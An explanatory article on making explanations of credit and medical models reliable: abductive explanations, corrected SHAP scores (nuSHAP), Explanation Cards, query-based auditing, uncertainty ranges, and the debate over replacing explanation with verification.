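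Interpretability seems to reduce performance only modestly. The part of the model that handles concepts accounts for 4 per cent of its parameters, and in experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed small and didn't grow. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This difference in training makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to interpretability. The comparison also leaves out the strongest commercial models, which an employer could use instead.

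Of these approaches, this one comes closest to giving an applicant the actual grounds for a model's output. Before relying on it, an employer would need to check the relevant concepts for hidden content such as gender, measure the remainder on real applications, and test whether the recommendations are good. If the application is a form with a few dozen fields, a scoring table or an additive model would be easier to check because it has no hidden step between the fields and the score.

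## What research could make explanations reliable?

A bank that keeps a complicated credit model needs explanations that support definite conclusions. Some researchers are trying to prove which inputs guarantee a decision, or to repair SHAP. Others attach clear limits to existing explanations, query the model to answer specific questions, or measure how uncertain an attribution is. Some sceptics think most of this effort should go into testing how well models perform.

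### Reasons that guarantee the decision

Attribution scores don't show which inputs were enough to produce a decision. Logic-based methods look for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Researchers call the set an abductive explanation if dropping any input from it would break the guarantee. In the two-input tree for which SHAP gave input 1 a score of zero, Létoffé and colleagues find that the only abductive explanation is input 1 by itself.

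Suppose a bank uses this small decision tree:

- If debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, refuse.
- Otherwise, if there are no late payments, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse anyone who has been in their job for less than two years, and approve the rest.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping those needed to guarantee the decision. For example, a lender refuses an applicant with high debts, late payments and only fourteen months in the job. The procedure can drop debts, because late payments and a short time in the job still guarantee a refusal. It must keep late payments, since somebody with low debts and no late payments would get the loan, and it must keep time in the job for a similar reason. The explanation is "late payments and a short time in the job". If the procedure instead tries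 to drop late payments first and time in the job second, it can drop both, and the explanation is "high debts".

Both explanations are correct, and neither contains a superfluous input. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) treats finding the shortest one as a separate problem. But the shortest may not help the applicant most, because paying off the debts would not be enough to change the decision. Contrastive explanations can show the applicant what would need to change. They are minimal sets of inputs that could alter the decision if changed, in this case "debts and late payments" and "debts and time in the job". This applicant could reduce the debts and wait ten months. Once software has found all explanations of one kind, it can derive the other kind from them.

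Fast algorithms can find an abductive explanation for decision trees and several other types of model, but the task is much harder for random forests and neural networks. Dropping each input from a network's explanation requires a proof that no combination of values for the free inputs changes the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard approach, which calls a verification program repeatedly until no more inputs can be dropped.

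*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by replacing exact proofs with upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the decision holds for everything within the bounds, it holds for the network too. If the bounds are loose, the explanation may include inputs it doesn't need. The method can also drop many inputs at once by adding up their worst-case effects. Testing each input separately would be unsafe. In the bank's tree, for example, one can drop debts alone or late payments alone, but dropping both allows an approval. *FAME*'s explanations were shorter than those of the leading earlier method and took less time to produce. They also included the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs.

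Their guarantee covers only a region around the case, such as all images in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. A similar guarantee for a loan might not cover an applicant with half the debts. Without a limited region, the guarantee must hold even for impossible applicants, such as a 17-year-old with twenty years in the same job, so an explanation may include inputs just to rule them out. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that the guarantee also covers only the decision. If the threshold is 0.70, scores of 0.69 and 0.05 both lead to refusal, and the guarantee does not distinguish between them.

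A lender could test whether the method is practical by explaining several thousand real refusals. If most explanations needed 15 of 20 inputs, they would be correct but of little use. If three or four were usually enough, researchers could plant errors in volunteers' files and see whether people found more of the errors with these explanations than with SHAP's top four inputs.

### Corrected SHAP scores

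Some users want a ranking of inputs instead of a set. For them, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace SHAP's value function, the source of its misleading scores:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

In the two-input tree, fixing input 1 guarantees the output but fixing input 2 does not, so input 1 scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. SHAP gave them 0 and 0.25. In the bank's tree, the three inputs can be fixed in six different orders. The output becomes guaranteed when debts are fixed in four of those orders, when late payments are fixed in one, and when time in the job is fixed in one, so their scores are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

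With this value function, an input gets a score of zero exactly when it belongs to no abductive explanation. Larger outputs elsewhere in the model can't distort the scores, because the scores depend only on the guarantee. The method also works for outputs that aren't numbers, such as a diagnosis.

The corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether an input helped or hurt the applicant. If the model's output is a number, the user also has to choose how large a change in it must be to count. In the linear model from the earlier sections, the inputs are income and missed payments. If any change in the output counts, only the two inputs together guarantee the output, so each gets a score of one half for every applicant.

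Nobody has found a fast way to compute the corrected scores exactly. A program called nuSHAP estimates them by sampling, which requires repeatedly checking whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. These checks are fast for several types of model, including decision trees. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a finite collection of cases, so an input with a score of zero might still change the decision for someone outside that collection.

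Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings of inputs with SHAP's on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top-ranked inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a table with four inputs to 0 on the digits. They conclude that the two programs' results have essentially no correlation, but that conclusion is too strong for the smallest tables. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

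The comparison shows that the correction matters in practice, but it doesn't show that nuSHAP's shortcut is safe. Researchers could test the shortcut on models trained with real loan data and small enough for exact checks, counting how often it gives a score of zero to an input that can change the decision. An auditor who wants to clear a model of using a protected characteristic would need that error rate to be very low.

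### Explanations with stated limits

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the familiar explanation methods and adding a statement of what the user can conclude. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, and gives a counterfactual explanation that the loan would have been approved with a balance of $14,000. The applicant plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and apply again at 34. This plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt the application and that being two years older won't matter, but neither assumption follows from the counterfactual.

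The lender checks such assumptions against the model and reports the results on an Explanation Card. One sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. More savings would also work, and housing and other loans make no difference. But a new job or another dependant could change the decision, and the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. That last condition is strange enough that the applicant might want to contest it. The card also describes a group of similar applicants who get the same decision and the same advice. As the earlier theorems on informative explanations suggest, a counterfactual with a stated region of validity gives the user information about the model that a counterfactual alone may not.

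A second card is for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients of 53 have values around zero. This does not necessarily mean that the model would give the patient a higher risk at 53, though a doctor might conclude that it would. In another of the paper's examples, similar patients' SHAP values rose with age, but one patient's prediction fell when only age increased. Changing the age had also changed the SHAP values of other inputs.

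The card guards against this by testing a region defined by the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. Software varies the age of each patient in that region and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the SHAP plot as showing how the prediction changes with age if the two lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. The lines depend on which patients the software tested, so they are good evidence but not proof.

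Günther and colleagues also prove a bound for the case where, in some region, each of d SHAP values depends almost entirely on its own input, with an unexplained variance of at most ε. A sum of separate curves, one per input, then matches the model in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With 10 inputs and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. An error of that size could be the difference between a score of 0.61 and one of 0.71, so even a small unexplained variance can matter near a threshold.

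The main burden is checking the model around every case. With a small decision tree, the lender can read the region where a decision holds from the branches. For a neural network, bounds like those in *FAME* could prove that a decision holds throughout a region, and similar tools might establish how fast a gradient can change. But the region may be tiny. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on complex photographs, even networks trained to be robust may have provably safe regions spanning only a few pixels. A card also stops being valid when the lender retrains its model.

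Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help suppliers meet the AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems be able to interpret their outputs. Their paper leaves user studies to future research. A suitable trial would give half of the participants a bare counterfactual and the other half a card, then ask everyone to choose among several plans for a new application. The researchers would then run the plans through the model to see which ones succeed. To be useful, cards would have to help people avoid plans that fail without putting them off plans that work.

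### Asking the model directly

Someone with a specific question may not need a feature attribution, because they can query the model directly. One query is enough to check whether an application would have succeeded with debt payments at 38 per cent of income. Checking whether the model reacts to a given input at all takes more queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many.

Suppose the output can change by at most 1 unit per unit of input. A tester raises the input by random amounts of up to 0.05 and wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01. If the output rises by 0.01 at some point, it must still be above its starting level everywhere within 0.01 of that point. This window is 0.02 wide and covers 40 per cent of the range, so a random query misses it 60 per cent of the time. Five queries all miss it only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). For p inputs that have an effect only in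 combination, the chance of finding it with n queries is

1 − (1 − 0.4ᵖ)ⁿ

| Inputs in the combination | Chance that one query reveals the effect | Queries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 |
| 2 | 16% | 14 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 35 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 224 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 22,000 |

These figures assume that the window lies entirely inside the tested range. If the effect is greatest at the end of the range, half of the window falls outside, and a single input needs 11 queries. Ten inputs could need about 22 million. The test gives no false alarms, because any change in the output proves that the model reacts. But failing to find a change means little unless the tester knows how steeply the model's output can change. A decision tree's output can jump, so it has no such limit. A tester who can see the tree should instead test values on both sides of each split.

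Queries also cost money when a company provides the model, such as a language model, over the internet. With default settings, SHAP needs 500 additional queries to explain one output and LIME needs 5,000, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method uses only outputs the system has already produced. It learns to predict those outputs from random subsets of the inputs, and measures an input's importance by how much its value changes the prediction. On a model that predicts the outcome of court appeals, the method agreed with passages people had marked as important slightly better than SHAP did (0.77 against 0.74, with 0.47 for random scores). This only tests plausibility, though, and the method can give credit to an input the system never uses if it correlates with one the system does use. An auditor without access to the model could use the method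 to decide what to ask the company.

Direct querying depends on auditors asking the right questions, so a good experiment would test whether they do. Researchers could hide rules in lending models, such as a penalty for young people in certain postcodes, and give professional auditors either a fixed number of queries or a set of attributions. If the auditors with queries found more of the hidden rules, including those that combine features such as age and postcode, regulators would have a reason to demand access to models.

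### Uncertainty estimates

A refusal letter with the attributions "debts: −0.10, late payments: −0.07" doesn't show whether a second run could reverse their order. Chugh and colleagues trace the uncertainty in explanations like LIME's to random sampling, the poor fit of the linear model, and noise in the outputs. Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP report a range for each attribution. With these, the letter might give −0.12 to −0.08 for debts and −0.11 to −0.03 for late payments. The ranges overlap, so the bank shouldn't present debts as clearly the more important reason.

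The calculation starts with a broad range of possible values for each coefficient and narrows it as queries come in. Chugh and colleagues choose each new case z by maximising

π(z) × zᵀVz

where π(z) is larger for cases closer to the one explained, and V describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. They prove that returns diminish: with d inputs and t queries, their measure of the total information gained is at most 2d × log(1 + t/d). For 20 inputs, going from 200 to 2,000 queries raises this limit from 96 to 185, so ten times the work yields less than twice as much.

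Their theory assumes that the model's outputs near the case follow a straight line with random noise. A credit model's output may instead drop suddenly at 40 per cent debt. With enough queries, the range could then become very narrow around a slope that doesn't describe what would happen to the applicant. The range also doesn't account for the choice of baseline or the possibility that an equally accurate model would yield different reasons, so a narrow range shows mainly that the explanation is reproducible.

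Researchers can check the ranges given for attributions by running the same method with a very large number of queries. About 95 per cent of the ranges labelled "95 per cent" should contain the result. A harder test matters more for a refusal letter. Researchers would use the attributions and their ranges to predict the effects of specific changes to real applications, then submit the changed applications. The ranges should contain the actual effects about as often as their labels state.

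### Should verification replace explanation?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper that nearly 50 researchers published in February 2026, argues that reforms like these can't fix post-hoc explanation. It first objects, much as Lipton did in 2016, that the field's aims are confused, so a method that helps developers may not help users or regulators. People also mistake facts about a model for facts about the world. A credit model might use age only to remove age-related noise from other inputs. Age would then get a large attribution even if it had no statistical relationship with default.

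The paper repeats Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would make the complicated model unnecessary. It then argues that an imperfect explanation is a second, simpler model that doesn't match the first, so explaining how the two are related requires a third, and so on without end. According to the paper, having experts review such explanations would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation".

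The sceptics would rather have experts test a model's outputs against real outcomes, certify it for particular uses, and keep records for audits. Like other critics, they compare relying on such a model to using paracetamol without fully knowing how it works. Records are especially important when several language models work together and choose their own tools, because an explanation of the final output may miss earlier steps. Developers could still use attribution methods to find faults, but nobody should present the results to the public as explanations.

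The best answer is that an explanation doesn't have to be a second model. "Late payments and a short time in the job guarantee a refusal" is a claim about the bank's own model, and someone can prove it without a third model. The result of a direct query is equally easy to check. These methods also start from a definite question, which answers much of the complaint about confused aims. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorems are among the most damaging to SHAP, conclude that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve" but may require new methods with stated assumptions.

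Verification might show that a model is right about 95 of 100 applicants, but that wouldn't help one of the other five show that the bank used the wrong debt figure. An expert could review the case, but would work faster knowing which figures affected the decision. Verifying a loan model also differs from testing a drug, because a drug trial follows the patients who didn't get the drug, whereas a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

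The sceptics are right that testing should come first, because even a proven reason is a bad one if the model is bad. A lender could learn more from its tests by approving a small random share of the applicants its model rejects and recording who repays. To find out whether explanations add anything to testing, it could randomly assign complaints to two groups of reviewers. Both would get the applicant's file and the model's test results, but only one would get guaranteed reasons and permission to query the model. If an independent investigation found that both groups had corrected the same number of wrong refusals, the sceptics would have a strong case for spending the money on testing.
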